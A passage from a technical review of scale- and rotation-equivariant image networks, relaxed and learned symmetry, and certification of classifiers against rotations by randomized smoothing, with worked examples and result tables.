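Rahman and Yeh claim an equivariance error of exactly zero. They define shrinking an image using the discrete Fourier transform, which writes a row of N pixels as a sum of waves, with one coefficient X[k] for each frequency k. They keep the coefficients of the lowest frequencies, discard the others and convert back to a shorter row. These shrinkings compose exactly, because keeping the lowest 20 frequencies and then the lowest 10 is the same as keeping the lowest 10 at once.

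With this definition, a network is equivariant if each output coefficient Y[k] depends only on input coefficients of frequency k or lower. Shrinking leaves the low-frequency input coefficients unchanged, so the remaining output coefficients are computed from the same values as before. Applying the network and then discarding the output's high frequencies therefore gives the same result as discarding the input's high frequencies first.

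A convolution that wraps around at the image's edges multiplies each coefficient by a fixed number, so it meets this condition for any shrinking factor, including fractional ones such as five pixels to three. The lemma in *DISCO* that exact filters exist only for whole-number factors therefore cannot hold for every way of shrinking.

The usual nonlinearity, which sets negative values to zero, breaks the condition. Shrinking the two-pixel row [3, −1] to one pixel gives its mean, 1, which the nonlinearity leaves unchanged. Applying the nonlinearity first gives [3, 0], whose mean is 1.5. Rahman and Yeh therefore compute each output frequency separately: they remove all higher frequencies from the input, apply the nonlinearity and keep only the coefficient they need. In the example, applying the nonlinearity to the input's mean gives the output's mean, 1. Applying it to the full row gives [3,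 0], from which they keep only the alternating part, plus and minus 1.5. The output is [2.5, −0.5], whose mean is 1, as required.

Doing this for every frequency takes a lot of computation, so they enforce equivariance only at resolutions chosen in advance. For digits, these are every size from 8 to 28 pixels, and for photographs, they are steps of eight pixels. When they put the ordinary nonlinearity back, the equivariance error on digits rose from 0 to 7.32, but accuracy also rose slightly, from 98.89 to 98.97 percent.

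The zero also applies only to the features, not the label. A strictly invariant classifier would be limited by the smallest image, so Rahman and Yeh let the final classifier make a separate prediction for each resolution. They train it to do at least as well on a larger version of an image as on a smaller one. The predicted label of a digit can therefore change when the image shrinks, even though its features change exactly as the theorem predicts.

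### Ordinary resizing and a camera that moves

Most software does not shrink images by discarding Fourier coefficients. For a row of nine pixels that are all black (0) except the second, which is 9, averaging groups of three gives [3, 0, 0], while the Fourier method gives [2.53, 1.35, −0.88]. The negative value is part of the ripples that the Fourier method produces around sharp edges. Rahman and Yeh acknowledge that practitioners use gentler filters because of these ripples.

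They therefore repeated their tests, applying a Gaussian blur before shrinking the images. The table shows results for colour photographs that they shrank to random sizes between 48 and 97 pixels. For the other networks, they enlarged all images to a common size. The errors compare squared lengths and apply to whole trained networks.

| Network | Fourier shrinking: accuracy, equivariance error | Gaussian shrinking: accuracy, equivariance error |
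|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.4%, 0.20 | 59.5%, 0.75 |
| Scale-space | 61.3%, 0.02 | 61.3%, 0.03 |
| Scale-steerable | 64.3%, 0.08 | 63.1%, 0.08 |
| *DISCO* | 56.7%, 0.05 | 51.9%, 0.04 |
| Fourier layers | 73.3%, 0.00 | 72.6%, 0.06 |

With the Gaussian blur, the Fourier network is still the most accurate, but its equivariance error is no longer zero and is twice that of the scale-space network. Here too, a lower equivariance error does not always bring higher accuracy, since *DISCO* has a lower error than the scale-steerable network but classifies worse. Accuracy also depends on how researchers prepare the images. When Rahman and Yeh padded the small photographs with black instead of enlarging them, the scale-steerable network's accuracy was 55.3 instead of 64.3 percent. On digits, they measured an equivariance error of 0.44 for a trained *DISCO* network, about a hundred times the 0.004 of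 its single random layer. The two tests also shrink the images differently, but a small error in one layer is clearly weak evidence of a small error in a finished network.

Moving a camera differs from all these tests. Shrinking a file shows the same scene with fewer pixels, so a car that filled half the frame still fills half. When the camera moves back, the number of pixels stays the same, but the car fills less of the frame and new surroundings appear at the edges. When the camera moves closer, the sensor records detail missing from the earlier photograph. The semigroup leaves out this direction, and no theorem about shrinking files covers it.

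When a camera moves forward, objects at different distances rescale by different amounts. If it moves five metres towards a car that is ten metres away, the car doubles in size, while a building 100 metres away grows by only 5 percent. *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (2025) adds a module to existing networks that makes their responses to such local changes more consistent. It reports improvements on three datasets and with six architectures, including higher accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but these measured improvements do not guarantee equivariance. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) uses the link between size and distance to improve depth estimates from a single image. Its proof of scale equivariance again treats the image as a continuous function.

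### Training at one size

Recent work judges scale equivariance less by its error than by whether a network can recognise objects at sizes it never saw in training. Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2026) argue in *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks* that seeing an object from one distance should be enough to recognise it from others. Their filters are weighted sums of derivatives of a Gaussian, which respond to slopes, curvatures and finer structure. Each derivative of order k is multiplied by σ^k, where σ is the width of the Gaussian. For example, an edge that rises from 0 to 1 over 10 pixels has a slope of 0.1, which falls to 0.05 when the image is enlarged twofold. Doubling σ doubles the factor applied to the slope, so their product stays the same.

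The network applies the same weights at several widths and pools over them. Perzanowski and Lindeberg prove that it is scale-invariant for continuous images. They also train it at one size, test it on images whose sizes span a factor of 4, and report good accuracy across this range for clothing, small photographs, traffic signs and aerial images. A smooth version of the maximum was the most reliable of three ways to pool over scales.

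Multiplying by σ^k works when σ matches the size of the object, but an enlarged file is also blurrier than a photograph taken from closer up. Shaska (2026), in *Graded convolutional networks*, examines this problem. If f_k stands for the derivatives of order k at a point, he divides each f_k by ρ^k, where

ρ = (Σ_k ‖f_k‖^(2/k))^(1/2).

Enlarging an image by λ divides f_k by λ^k and ρ by λ, so the ratio stays the same and the network does not need the scale as an input. Because variances add, an unknown Gaussian blur of variance b only shifts the features from scale s to scale s + b. If the features are normalised with the factor σ^k instead, the blur also makes the normalisation wrong.

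Shaska trained networks on sharp digits of a single size. His network was at least 92 percent accurate over a fourfold range of sizes. Under a two-pixel blur, its accuracy was 88.4 percent, compared with 66.2 percent for the same network with the factor σ^k, though that version was about one percentage point more accurate on sharp images. Adding his normalisation to the first layer of an earlier network by Lindeberg raised that network's accuracy under the same blur from 91.5 to 95.1 percent. The digits were on a plain background, so the results may not carry over to photographs.

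The normalisation is unstable in flat areas, where all derivatives are close to zero. With a slope of 0.01 and a curvature of 0.0001, ρ² is 0.0002 and the normalised curvature is 0.5. If the curvature changes to −0.0001, which barely alters the image, the normalised value becomes −0.5. Shaska proves that the features cannot extend continuously to a completely flat patch. He uses this sensitivity to tell apart images that continuous classifiers cannot separate, but an arbitrarily small change in brightness can also move the features by a fixed amount.

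## The case for relaxed or learned symmetry

Steerable filters and scale-equivariant layers extend built-in symmetry to more transformations, but for many images a designer should want less symmetry, because orientation carries part of the label. A strictly invariant classifier discards this information, which it needs to tell a 6 from a 9. It also discards weaker cues in upright photographs, where a band of blue is probably sky if it lies at the top and water if it lies at the bottom. *Learning Partial Equivariances from Data* (Romero and Lohit, 2021) points out that photographs show elephants standing or slightly tilted far more often than upside down.

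A short proof shows that no classifier can exactly ignore small tilts of every image and still respond to large ones.

### Small rotations add up to large ones

Suppose the scores never change when an image turns by 30 degrees or less:

f(R_θ x) = f(x) for every image x and every θ from −30° to 30°.

Suppose also that rotation is a true group action, so that R_α R_β = R_(α+β). Then

```
f(R_180 x) = f(R_30 R_150 x) = f(R_150 x)
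           = f(R_30 R_120 x) = f(R_120 x)
           = ...
           = f(R_30 x)       = f(x)
```

Each line applies the condition to a different image, starting with R_150 x, then R_120 x, and so on down to x. The same argument covers any other angle, because a rotation by φ is n rotations by φ/n, each smaller than 30 degrees if n is large enough. So f is invariant to all rotations and gives a 6 and a 9 the same output. Shrinking the range to one degree does not change this, since a half turn then takes 180 steps instead of six.

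Interpolation offers no way out, because exact invariance to an interpolated rotation is even more restrictive, as the 3 by 3 example showed.

Partial invariance therefore requires dropping one of two words from the condition. Dropping "never" allows the scores to change a little. If a turn of up to 30 degrees changes a score by at most ε, a half turn, made of six such steps, changes it by at most 6ε. So if the score for "6" has to fall by 12 points between an upright 6 and an upright 9, at least one of the six steps must change it by 2 points or more. In a good network, the score changes fastest near 90 degrees, where the digit is hardest to read.

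A relaxed guarantee can also give up covering the same range of rotations for every image. Romero and Lohit trained a network that labels a digit "6" if it lies within about 90 degrees of upright and "9" otherwise. An upright 6 keeps its label when rotated up to about 90 degrees in either direction, but a 6 that already leans by 80 degrees can rotate only about 10 degrees further in that direction. Because the safe range depends on the image, a guarantee for it has to be a per-input certificate.

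Romero and Lohit note that the proof leaves one exception, because partial equivariance is exact when the chosen transformations themselves form a group. The identity and the half turn form a group, as do the four rotations by multiples of 90 degrees. Rotations from −30 to 30 degrees do not, because two of them can add up to 60 degrees.

### The error that a wrong symmetry forces

The unavoidable error that Wang and colleagues derived for invariant classifiers adds up over all orbits to a floor under the error rate:

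error ≥ Σ [P(orbit) − P(most probable label in that orbit)].

Take round blue traffic signs with a white arrow, which order drivers to go straight on, right or left. Suppose that 25 percent of the images show "straight on", 20 percent "right" and 15 percent "left". The remaining 40 percent show no-entry signs, which never turn into any of the arrows. If the arrows are otherwise identical, the floor depends on the group as follows:

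| Built-in symmetry | Arrows that share an orbit | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter turns | straight on, right, left | 20% + 15% = 35% |
| Half turns | right, left | 15% |
| None | none | 0% |

Tasks with a numerical answer have a similar lower bound on error. The mean squared error is at least the variance of the true answer within the orbit. If each picture is equally likely to lean 10 degrees left or right, a rotation-invariant network estimating the lean can do no better than answer 0 every time, which gives a mean squared error of 100 square degrees.

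*The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) gives a simpler version for finite groups, as a ceiling on accuracy. The ceiling is the share of an image's orbit that has the most common label in that orbit, averaged over all images. With ten equally common printed digits, the share is 1 for eight of them and ½ for 6 and 9, so the ceiling is 90 percent.

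Wang and colleagues tested this with a D_4-invariant network. It reached 92.5 percent on printed digits, above the supposed ceiling, while an ordinary network reached 96.6 percent. They suggest that the true ceiling is higher because in some fonts a rotated 9 differs slightly from a 6, so the two digits do not always share an orbit. As the theory predicts, the invariant network still did much worse on these two digits, recognising 63 percent of the sixes and 76 percent of the nines, compared with 95 and 96 percent for the ordinary one. On handwritten digits it lost the most accuracy on the 2, scoring 91.8 percent against the ordinary network's 98.6 percent, because a mirrored 2 can look like a 5.

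Another experiment used a simulated robot with two tasks. The robot either stacked a triangle on a cube or pushed a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. A network that must mirror its action whenever the scene is mirrored can succeed at the pushing task at most half the time, because mirroring the scene reverses the network's action but not the correct direction. If a share c of the trials are stacking, the highest possible success rate is 0.5 + 0.5c. The measured rates were close to this limit, a closer match than in the previous experiment.

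If photographs are always upright, by contrast, no label in an elephant image's orbit conflicts with "elephant", so the error floor is zero. An invariant network can still perform worse because it cannot use orientation as a cue. Wang and colleagues built a sorting task in which the left and right sides of the table had different shades of grey, so the mirror image of a scene never occurred in the data. The mirror-equivariant network had to infer the sides from the shades and succeeded in 71.5 percent of trials, compared with 99.5 percent for an ordinary network that could use position directly.

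Yet unneeded symmetry sometimes helps, as it did when Weiler and Cesa kept the symmetries of the square in the late layers of their CIFAR networks. The theory gives a lower bound on error only where labels conflict, so in other cases designers have to test whether the symmetry helps.

### Learning which rotations to keep

Weiler and Cesa chose the symmetry of each layer by hand, whereas Romero and Lohit's Partial G-CNN learns it during training. The method modifies a group convolution by restricting the orientations at which a layer produces output. The layer draws these orientations at random from the range −θ to θ. It does so by drawing a number z between −1 and 1 and using the angle θz, which makes θ trainable because the effect of a small change in θ on the loss can be calculated. The layer covers the full circle when θ = 180° and applies only the upright filter when θ = 0°.

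If a layer keeps only the orientations from −90 to 90 degrees, turning the image by 60 degrees moves every response 60 degrees along the orientation axis. Responses between 30 and 90 degrees leave the range and others enter at the opposite end, so a third of the output is new. After a half turn all of it is new, which allows later layers to distinguish a 6 from a 9. The change grows with the angle and, as the composition argument requires, is not exactly zero even for small angles.

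The random draws weaken the guarantee further. Even if a Partial G-CNN learns to keep all rotations, its layers are equivariant only on average over many draws, so it lacks the exact guarantee of a p4 network.

Romero and Lohit tested whether the method can drop a harmful symmetry by rotating handwritten sixes by random angles and having networks classify whether each was within 90 degrees of upright. A strictly rotation-equivariant network scored 50 percent, which is chance, and the partially equivariant one scored 100 percent. They then compared small networks with two blocks of 32 channels and 16 sampled rotations. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 48.0 percent for an ordinary network, 51.6 percent for a strict one and 57.3 percent for a partial one. On rotated digits, where full symmetry is right, the strict and partial networks were nearly equal, at 99.24 and 99.18 percent.

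On CIFAR-10, a 13-layer network with eight rotations reached 92.0 percent accuracy, against 91.2 percent for an ordinary network. That gain of 0.8 percentage points is much smaller than the 5.5 points for the small networks, so some of the benefit evidently disappears as the ordinary network improves.

The learned ranges often narrowed in the middle of the network and widened again later. The later layers cannot restore the lost equivariance, and Romero and Lohit think these layers use the extra orientation channels to store different features for different poses. Forcing the ranges to shrink steadily with depth, as in the hand-designed networks, made the results slightly worse.

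However, all images in a dataset share these ranges, so a layer applies the same range to a 0, which looks the same after a half turn, and a 6, which becomes a 9. The safe range depends on the image, and *Self-Supervised Detection of Perfect and Partial Input-Dependent Symmetries* (2023) estimates a separate level of symmetry for each one.

### Filters that vary with position or pose

Van der Ouderaa, Romero and van der Wilk (2022), in *Relaxing Equivariance Constraints with Non-stationary Continuous Filters*, keep all orientations and let the filter itself change with them. In a strict group convolution, the weight between an input at pose v and an output at pose u depends only on their relative pose, v⁻¹u. The relaxed version also depends on v:

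h(u) = Σ_v k(v⁻¹u, v) f(v).

A small neural network computes k from sines and cosines of the two arguments. The frequencies for the second argument, ω′, control how fast the filter changes with absolute pose. In a simplified example, one weight might be 2 + 0.5 cos(ω′φ), where φ is the orientation. With ω′ = 0, the weight is 2.5 at every orientation and the layer is strictly equivariant. With ω′ = 1, the weight is 2.5 for upright features, 2 for features turned by 90 degrees and 1.5 for upside-down features.

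The frequencies cannot be trained on the classification loss alone, because freer filters usually fit the training images at least as well as strict ones. Van der Ouderaa and colleagues therefore add the penalty λ‖ω′‖², which pushes the filters towards strict symmetry. Romero and Lohit's Partial G-CNN has no such penalty, and in van der Ouderaa and colleagues' comparison, early stopping on the held-out loss sets its range instead.

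The comparison used small networks of the same design, and the three rotation-based ones used 16 sampled rotations. Each result is an average of three training runs. The researchers used held-out images to choose ω′ for the last row.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.8% | 46.2% | 54.0% |
| Strict rotation | 83.3% | 47.7% | 54.2% |
| Partial G-CNN | 85.9% | 50.6% | 59.6% |
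| Pose-dependent filters | 86.3% | 54.5% | 60.3% |

With augmentation, the two relaxed networks were within about one percentage point of each other and well ahead of the strict one. Learning ω′ during training worked about as well as choosing it by hand.

These figures are limited evidence about rotation for two reasons. An ordinary network with no rotation symmetry, but with filters that could vary with position, reached 58.1 percent on CIFAR-100 with augmentation, so that extra freedom may account for much of the gain. All the networks were also weak compared with Weiler and Cesa's ordinary network, which had already reached about 81 percent on the same photographs.

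### A strict path and a penalised free one

Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021), in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, add freedom next to the strict layer. Each layer multiplies its input by A + B, where A satisfies the equivariance constraint and B is an ordinary matrix of weights. Training minimises

loss = Σ_i ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) + Σ_l [ ‖A_l‖²/(2σ_a²) + ‖B_l‖²/(2σ_b²) ].

The first sum runs over the training examples and measures how badly the prediction f(x_i) fits the label y_i. The second runs over the layers and penalises the squared size of the weights. If σ_b is much smaller than σ_a, weights in B are penalised far more heavily than weights of the same size in A. *Regularizing Towards Soft Equivariance Under Mixed Symmetries* (2023) writes out the same penalty for the biases.

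Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of one feature's strength in four orientation channels. Invariance to quarter turns requires four equal weights, but the data call for 3, 2, 2 and 1. With σ_a² = 100,000 and σ_b² = 1, the values that Finzi and colleagues used in their mechanics experiments, the possible splits include these:

```
A              B               penalty on A    penalty on B
2  2  2  2     1  0  0  −1     0.00008         1
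0  0  0  0     3  2  2   1     0               9
```

Training prefers the first, in which A supplies what all orientations share and B supplies only the difference.

Finzi and colleagues tested this on simulated mechanical systems, with ten runs for each setting. When the symmetry was exact, the combined network did about as well as the strict one. When the symmetry was wrong, it matched an unconstrained network. When something like wind broke the symmetry slightly, it beat both. Their image experiment concerns translation, where A is an ordinary convolution and B a fully connected layer. On CIFAR-10, the error was 12.0 percent for the convolutional network, 12.6 percent for the combination and 37.6 percent for the fully connected network. Adding the free path therefore lowers accuracy only slightly even when the strict design is right, though it requires many more weights.

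Relaxing the symmetry with a squared penalty does lose the guarantee. The penalty's slope is zero at B = 0, so even a small gradient from the training data moves B away from zero. The same holds for ω′. Even on perfectly symmetric data, training usually produces a network that is only approximately equivariant.

In *A Regularization-Guided Equivariant Approach for Image Restoration*, Bai, Fu and colleagues (2025) use no strictly equivariant path and instead train an ordinary network with a penalty on its equivariance error. They apply a random rotation to the image and compute each layer's features. They then compare these with the original image's features, after rotating those and shifting their channels as a group convolution would. The penalty is the squared difference, summed over all layers. A penalty suits damaged photographs because rain or missing pixels need not share the scene's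 symmetry, and strict symmetry can then produce false textures in the repaired image.

Designers may also choose the wrong group. In *Image-to-Image Translation Framework Embedded with Rotation Symmetry Priors*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) learn the transformation group along with the filters. Their layers are exactly equivariant on the continuous plane. They prove that on pixels, the error approaches zero as the grid becomes finer only if training finds the right transformations for the data.

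A designer can relax some guarantees and keep others exact. For example, averaging a relaxed classifier's scores over an image and its mirror image makes the result exactly invariant to that reflection, but it can still change when the image is turned upside down.

### Augmentation, scale and unfamiliar images

A more radical position is that large networks need no built-in symmetry, because they can learn it from rotated training images. Schlesinger and colleagues cite several 2024 models of molecular structure as evidence that ordinary networks can outperform equivariant ones with the same amount of compute. In their own tests, which used a tool for measuring learned symmetry, data augmentation usually made the features of standard networks respond more consistently to transformations.

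*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) partly supports this view. In its tests on simulated collisions between rigid bodies, equivariant networks needed fewer training examples, but ordinary networks closed that gap with augmentation and enough passes through the data. The equivariant networks still did better at every amount of computation tested.

Later studies differ on whether built-in symmetry matters less as networks grow. *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026), on fluid flow, found it most useful for small networks and small datasets and less important for very large ones. With the full training set, a convolutional network trained without augmentation performed nearly as well as one trained with it, presumably because the data already contained similar flows in many orientations. *Scaling Laws and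 Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) found that, for forces between atoms, the advantage of networks with more built-in symmetry instead grew with scale.

The laws governing atoms and colliding bodies do not depend on direction, so none of these studies tests a symmetry that the data only partly obey. Photographs only partly obey such symmetries, so the case for strict symmetry is weaker for them. Orientation is arbitrary in pathology images, so the atomic results are a better guide there, though still an indirect one.

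Comparisons can also be unfair to augmentation. In *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate*, networks augmented only during training failed to reach the target accuracy once the group had more than three members, but the equivariant network did reach it. The gap closed when the augmented networks also averaged over all rotated inputs at prediction time, so this averaging explains the advantage of equivariant networks that pool only their final scores. The result does not extend to group convolutions, which also keep their intermediate features equivariant.

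Accuracy is a separate matter from the guarantee, whichever way these comparisons go. Suppose a network gives each training image and all its rotated copies the same scores. Adding a term that is zero on all those images but large on some other image would not change the training loss, so success on the training data cannot rule out the network with the added term. A p4 network with pooling cannot represent such a term unless the term is itself invariant.

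Schlesinger and colleagues cite two 2023 studies as evidence that errors linked to unlearned symmetry may appear on inputs further from the training data. In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026), which uses sets of points in space instead of images, augmentation gave an ordinary network the accuracy of an equivariant one but never its exact symmetry. When the training data covered only some of the rotations, scaling up closed neither the accuracy gap nor the symmetry gap. On a slide from a new scanner, an augmented classifier may lose both its accuracy and its consistency, while a strictly invariant one still gives the same label after every quarter turn of the file, although that label may be wrong.

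## The case for certification by randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can provide a guarantee for individual images even when the trained network has no built-in symmetry. It derives the guarantee from how often the network predicts each class across many randomly altered copies of an image.

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, since its theorem requires no assumptions about the layers. It can cover every angle in an interval, which the grid symmetries cannot, and its proofs for rotation explicitly account for interpolation error. Each certificate also has a limited range, so the classifier can still tell a 6 from a 9.

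### Votes over noisy copies

The basic theorem concerns pixel noise. Let f be any classifier, and let ε be Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the label c for which the probability of f(x + ε) = c is highest.

Suppose f gives the winning label to at least a share p_A of the noisy copies and every other label to at most a share p_B. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* proves that g keeps its label for every change δ to the pixels whose length is less than

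radius = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The proof is based on the worst classifier that could have produced the same vote. Moving the image by δ moves all its noisy copies by δ, and the winning label loses most if the boundary of its region is a plane perpendicular to δ. Even then, its share is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), and no other label's share exceeds Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, a change of length 0.3 leaves the winner with at least 75 percent and any rival with at most 25 percent. The two bounds meet at 50 percent at a length of 0.64.

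The theorem holds for "any deterministic or random function" (*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, 2024). But the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the base classifier f, and the radius is useful only if f recognises noisy images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that smoothed classifiers tend to perform poorly because ordinary networks do not recognise such images, and describes training on noisy images as a remedy.

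Nobody can compute the exact shares for a large network, so the program estimates them from samples and replaces p_A with a lower confidence bound, which limits the radius. If all 10,000 noisy copies get the same label and the accepted risk of error is 0.1 percent, the bound is p_A ≥ 0.9993. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 1.60, and ten times as many samples raise it only to 1.91. If the vote is too close to identify the most common label with confidence, the program abstains.

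A radius of this size does not directly cover a rotation. If the left half of a 224 by 224 greyscale image is black (0) and the right half is white (1), rotating it by just 0.1 degrees changes it by a Euclidean distance of about 1.7, because the edge shifts in almost every row.

### Noise on the angle

One way around this is to randomise the angle instead of the pixels. The classifier then votes over rotated copies R_β x, where β is a normally distributed angle with standard deviation σ. If rotations composed exactly, the vote on an image already rotated by γ would satisfy

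f(R_β R_γ x) = f(R_(β+γ) x).

Rotating the image by γ would therefore shift the centre of the angle distribution from 0 to γ. The theorem would apply with the angle in place of the pixels, and g would keep its label whenever |γ| < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). With σ = 30 degrees and the same vote of 0.9 to 0.1, the certificate would cover rotations of up to 38.4 degrees in either direction, regardless of image size.

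Fischer and colleagues prove this for every transformation that composes by adding its parameters. *TPC* (2022) notes that rotations of three-dimensional point clouds also compose.

For pixel images, the proof fails at the equality above. The vote on R_γ x uses images interpolated twice, which differ from the images interpolated once in the vote on x, as the single bright pixel in the 3 by 3 example showed. The vote on x does not limit how f labels the twice-interpolated images. A contrived classifier could detect the extra blur and give one label to all the images interpolated once and another to all those interpolated twice. Both votes would then be unanimous, but for different classes.

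Smoothing over angles may still help in practice. Fischer and colleagues took an ordinary classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and attacked it by trying 100 random angles within 30 degrees and choosing the most harmful one. Its accuracy fell from 76 to 56 percent. Voting over 1,000 rotated copies of each attacked image restored accuracy to 76 percent without retraining. On CIFAR-10, smoothing raised accuracy under attack from 26 to 85 percent. These results suggest that smoothing is a useful defence, but it does not provide a certificate here because the theorem's assumption does not hold.

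### Absorbing the interpolation error

To repair the proof, Fischer and colleagues use two layers of voting. They first find a number E that bounds the length of the composition error R_β R_γ x − R_(β+γ) x. Then they replace f with an inner classifier h whose label cannot change when the pixels change by a length of up to E. For the labels, if not for the images, the missing equality holds again:

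h(R_β R_γ x) = h(R_(β+γ) x).

The theorem now applies to the outer vote over angles. The inner classifier is also smoothed. It adds pixel noise to each rotated copy and takes a vote. The CIFAR-10 experiments used E = 0.55 and pixel noise with σ = 0.3. By the radius formula, with p_B = 1 − p_A, the inner vote at an angle has a radius of at least E only if about 97 percent of the noisy copies agree.

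Nesting the votes multiplies the computation. With 50 angles and 15,000 noisy copies at each, one CIFAR-10 image needed 750,000 runs of the network, which took about 90 seconds. Using 200 angles raised certified accuracy for rotations within 30 degrees from 19 to 25 percent, but took almost six minutes per image.

A bound E that holds for every random angle β would be hard to compute and very loose, so Fischer and colleagues let it fail with a small probability ρ. They subtract ρ from p_A and add it to p_B before computing the radius. In the earlier example, ρ = 0.001 reduces the certificate from 38.4 to 38.3 degrees. The bound must still cover every angle γ available to the attacker, who would choose the worst one. For small images, they use interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and an upper limit for every pixel over a whole range of γ.

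On ImageNet, this took too much computation, so they tried ten random values of γ instead. The resulting certificates formally cover only random rotations, not the worst-case rotation. The table gives their results for a range of 30 degrees, corrected for a programming error in the original publication. The second column is a lower confidence bound on the share of images for which the error limit holds.

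| Error limit E | Share of images within the limit | Certified accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 75% | 12% |
| 1.20 | 97% | 9% |
| 1.35 | 99% | 6% |

A higher limit covers more images but requires a stronger base classifier. With the highest limit, certified accuracy was 50 percent on a version of ImageNet with only ten classes. Because these images are as large as those in the full dataset, Fischer and colleagues conclude that the weakness of the base classifier, not image size, limits the method.

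### Certifying an image that may already be rotated

A certificate against pixel noise can start from either the original image or an altered one. If x′ lies within 0.5 of x, then x lies within 0.5 of x′, so a certificate around x′ with a radius larger than 0.5 also covers x. This reasoning fails for interpolated rotations because they have no inverse.

Fischer and colleagues distinguish two guarantees. For a distributional guarantee, developers measure what share of a test set they can certify before deployment, and expect the same share of new images from the same source to be robust. An individual guarantee covers a single image that arrives during use, possibly after an attacker has rotated it, and ensures that it gets the same label as the unseen original.

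Distributional and individual guarantees both fit the idea of a per-input certificate. A hospital can use a distributional guarantee to choose between two classifiers, but it needs an individual one to know whether someone changed the label of the scan now on the screen by rotating it.

To give an individual guarantee, the program must bound the composition error without access to the original image, so it works out which originals could have produced the image it received. Suppose a pixel of the rotated image has the value 0.9 and got 80 percent of its weight from one original pixel p and 20 percent from others. The others lie between 0 and 1, so p must be at least (0.9 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.875. Each rotated pixel yields such limits. The program combines them, repeats the calculation with the narrower limits, and then computes the largest error possible for any original that fits them. If the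 limits for a pixel contradict each other over some range of angles, the image cannot have been rotated by any angle in that range.

In a test on handwritten digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 10 degrees, the smoothed classifier labelled 82 percent of the images correctly, and for 81 percent the program could prove that the original had the same label. It took about 25 seconds per image. Interval limits can become very loose, and the main results include this test only for digits.

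A method that needs less computation uses one error limit for the whole data distribution, so the limit fails for some images. For 91 of 100 digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, it certified that the label was correct and matched the label of the unrotated digit.

### Many angles, one rotation each

In transformation-specific smoothing (TSS), Li and colleagues avoid composing rotations by rotating the original image just once for each angle. They add random noise only to the pixels.

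The program chooses angles α₁ to α_N across the interval and takes a noisy vote on each rotated image. The same label must win every time. The smallest of the resulting radii is

radius = (σ/2) min_i (Φ⁻¹(p_A at α_i) − Φ⁻¹(p_B at α_i)).

Next, the program bounds how far any other rotated image can be from its nearest neighbour among the chosen ones:

gap = max over α in [a, b] of min_i ‖R_α x − R_(α_i) x‖.

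If the gap is smaller than the certified radius, every rotated image in the interval lies within that radius of a chosen image, so all of them get the same label.

For the half-black, half-white picture, a radius of 0.64 covers rotations of about 0.038 degrees to either side of a chosen angle. The chosen angles can therefore be about 0.076 degrees apart, and covering the interval from −30 to 30 degrees takes roughly 800 of them. Adding angles always shrinks the gap between them, but more sampling does not reduce the composition error in Fischer and colleagues' method, which depends on the image and the interpolation.

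The gap is a maximum over infinitely many angles, so measuring at a few is not enough. Li and colleagues divide each interval between chosen angles into a much finer grid and compute the squared image distance at each grid angle. They also derive a limit L on how fast the squared distance can change with the angle. To get L, they multiply each pixel's distance from the centre by the contrast and brightness along the pixel's path, then add up the results. Between two neighbouring grid angles, the squared distance is at most the average of the two measured values plus L times the spacing.

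Only the coarse angles require votes from the network. In one CIFAR-10 setting with 556 coarse angles and 200 fine ones between each neighboring pair, the gap calculation took under two seconds with ten parallel processes. A single grid that fine would have required votes at about 111,000 angles. The gap does not depend on the network, so researchers can compute it once for each test image and reuse it for other classifiers.

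This calculation requires the pixels to change gradually. When a square image rotates, a pixel near its border can switch suddenly from image to padding. Li and colleagues therefore apply a black circular mask, which makes the certificate independent of the padding.

The probability of a false certificate does not grow with the number of angles. If the label changes somewhere in the interval, at least one chosen angle has a true radius smaller than the gap, and the program issues a certificate only if that angle passes its test by mistake. A limit of 0.1 percent on the probability of a mistake at each angle therefore also applies to the whole interval.

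However, the certificate starts from the unrotated image, so Fischer and colleagues classify Li and colleagues' approach as giving a distributional guarantee but not an individual one.

### What TSS certified in 2021

Li and colleagues tested 500 images from each dataset, with a failure probability of 0.1 percent. The table also shows accuracy under the stronger of two attacks that search for harmful angles, for both the smoothed classifier and an ordinary network of the same architecture.

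| Images and range | Certified accuracy | Smoothed, under attack | Ordinary, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, ±50° | 97.4% | 98.2% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | 70.6% | 76.4% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ±30° | 63.6% | 69.4% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |

Fischer and colleagues' method, in the version that computes a separate error limit for each test image, had certified 82 percent of the digits against rotations within 50 degrees and 22 percent of CIFAR-10 images within 30 degrees. It also certified 16 percent of ImageNet images, but only against random rotations. TSS gave the first substantial certificates against worst-case rotations at ImageNet scale.

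The share of images that keep the correct label at every angle lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. For the smoothed ImageNet classifier, that is between 30.4 and 37.8 percent of the test images. Because the test used only 500 images, the 30.4 percent has a sampling uncertainty of about four percentage points.

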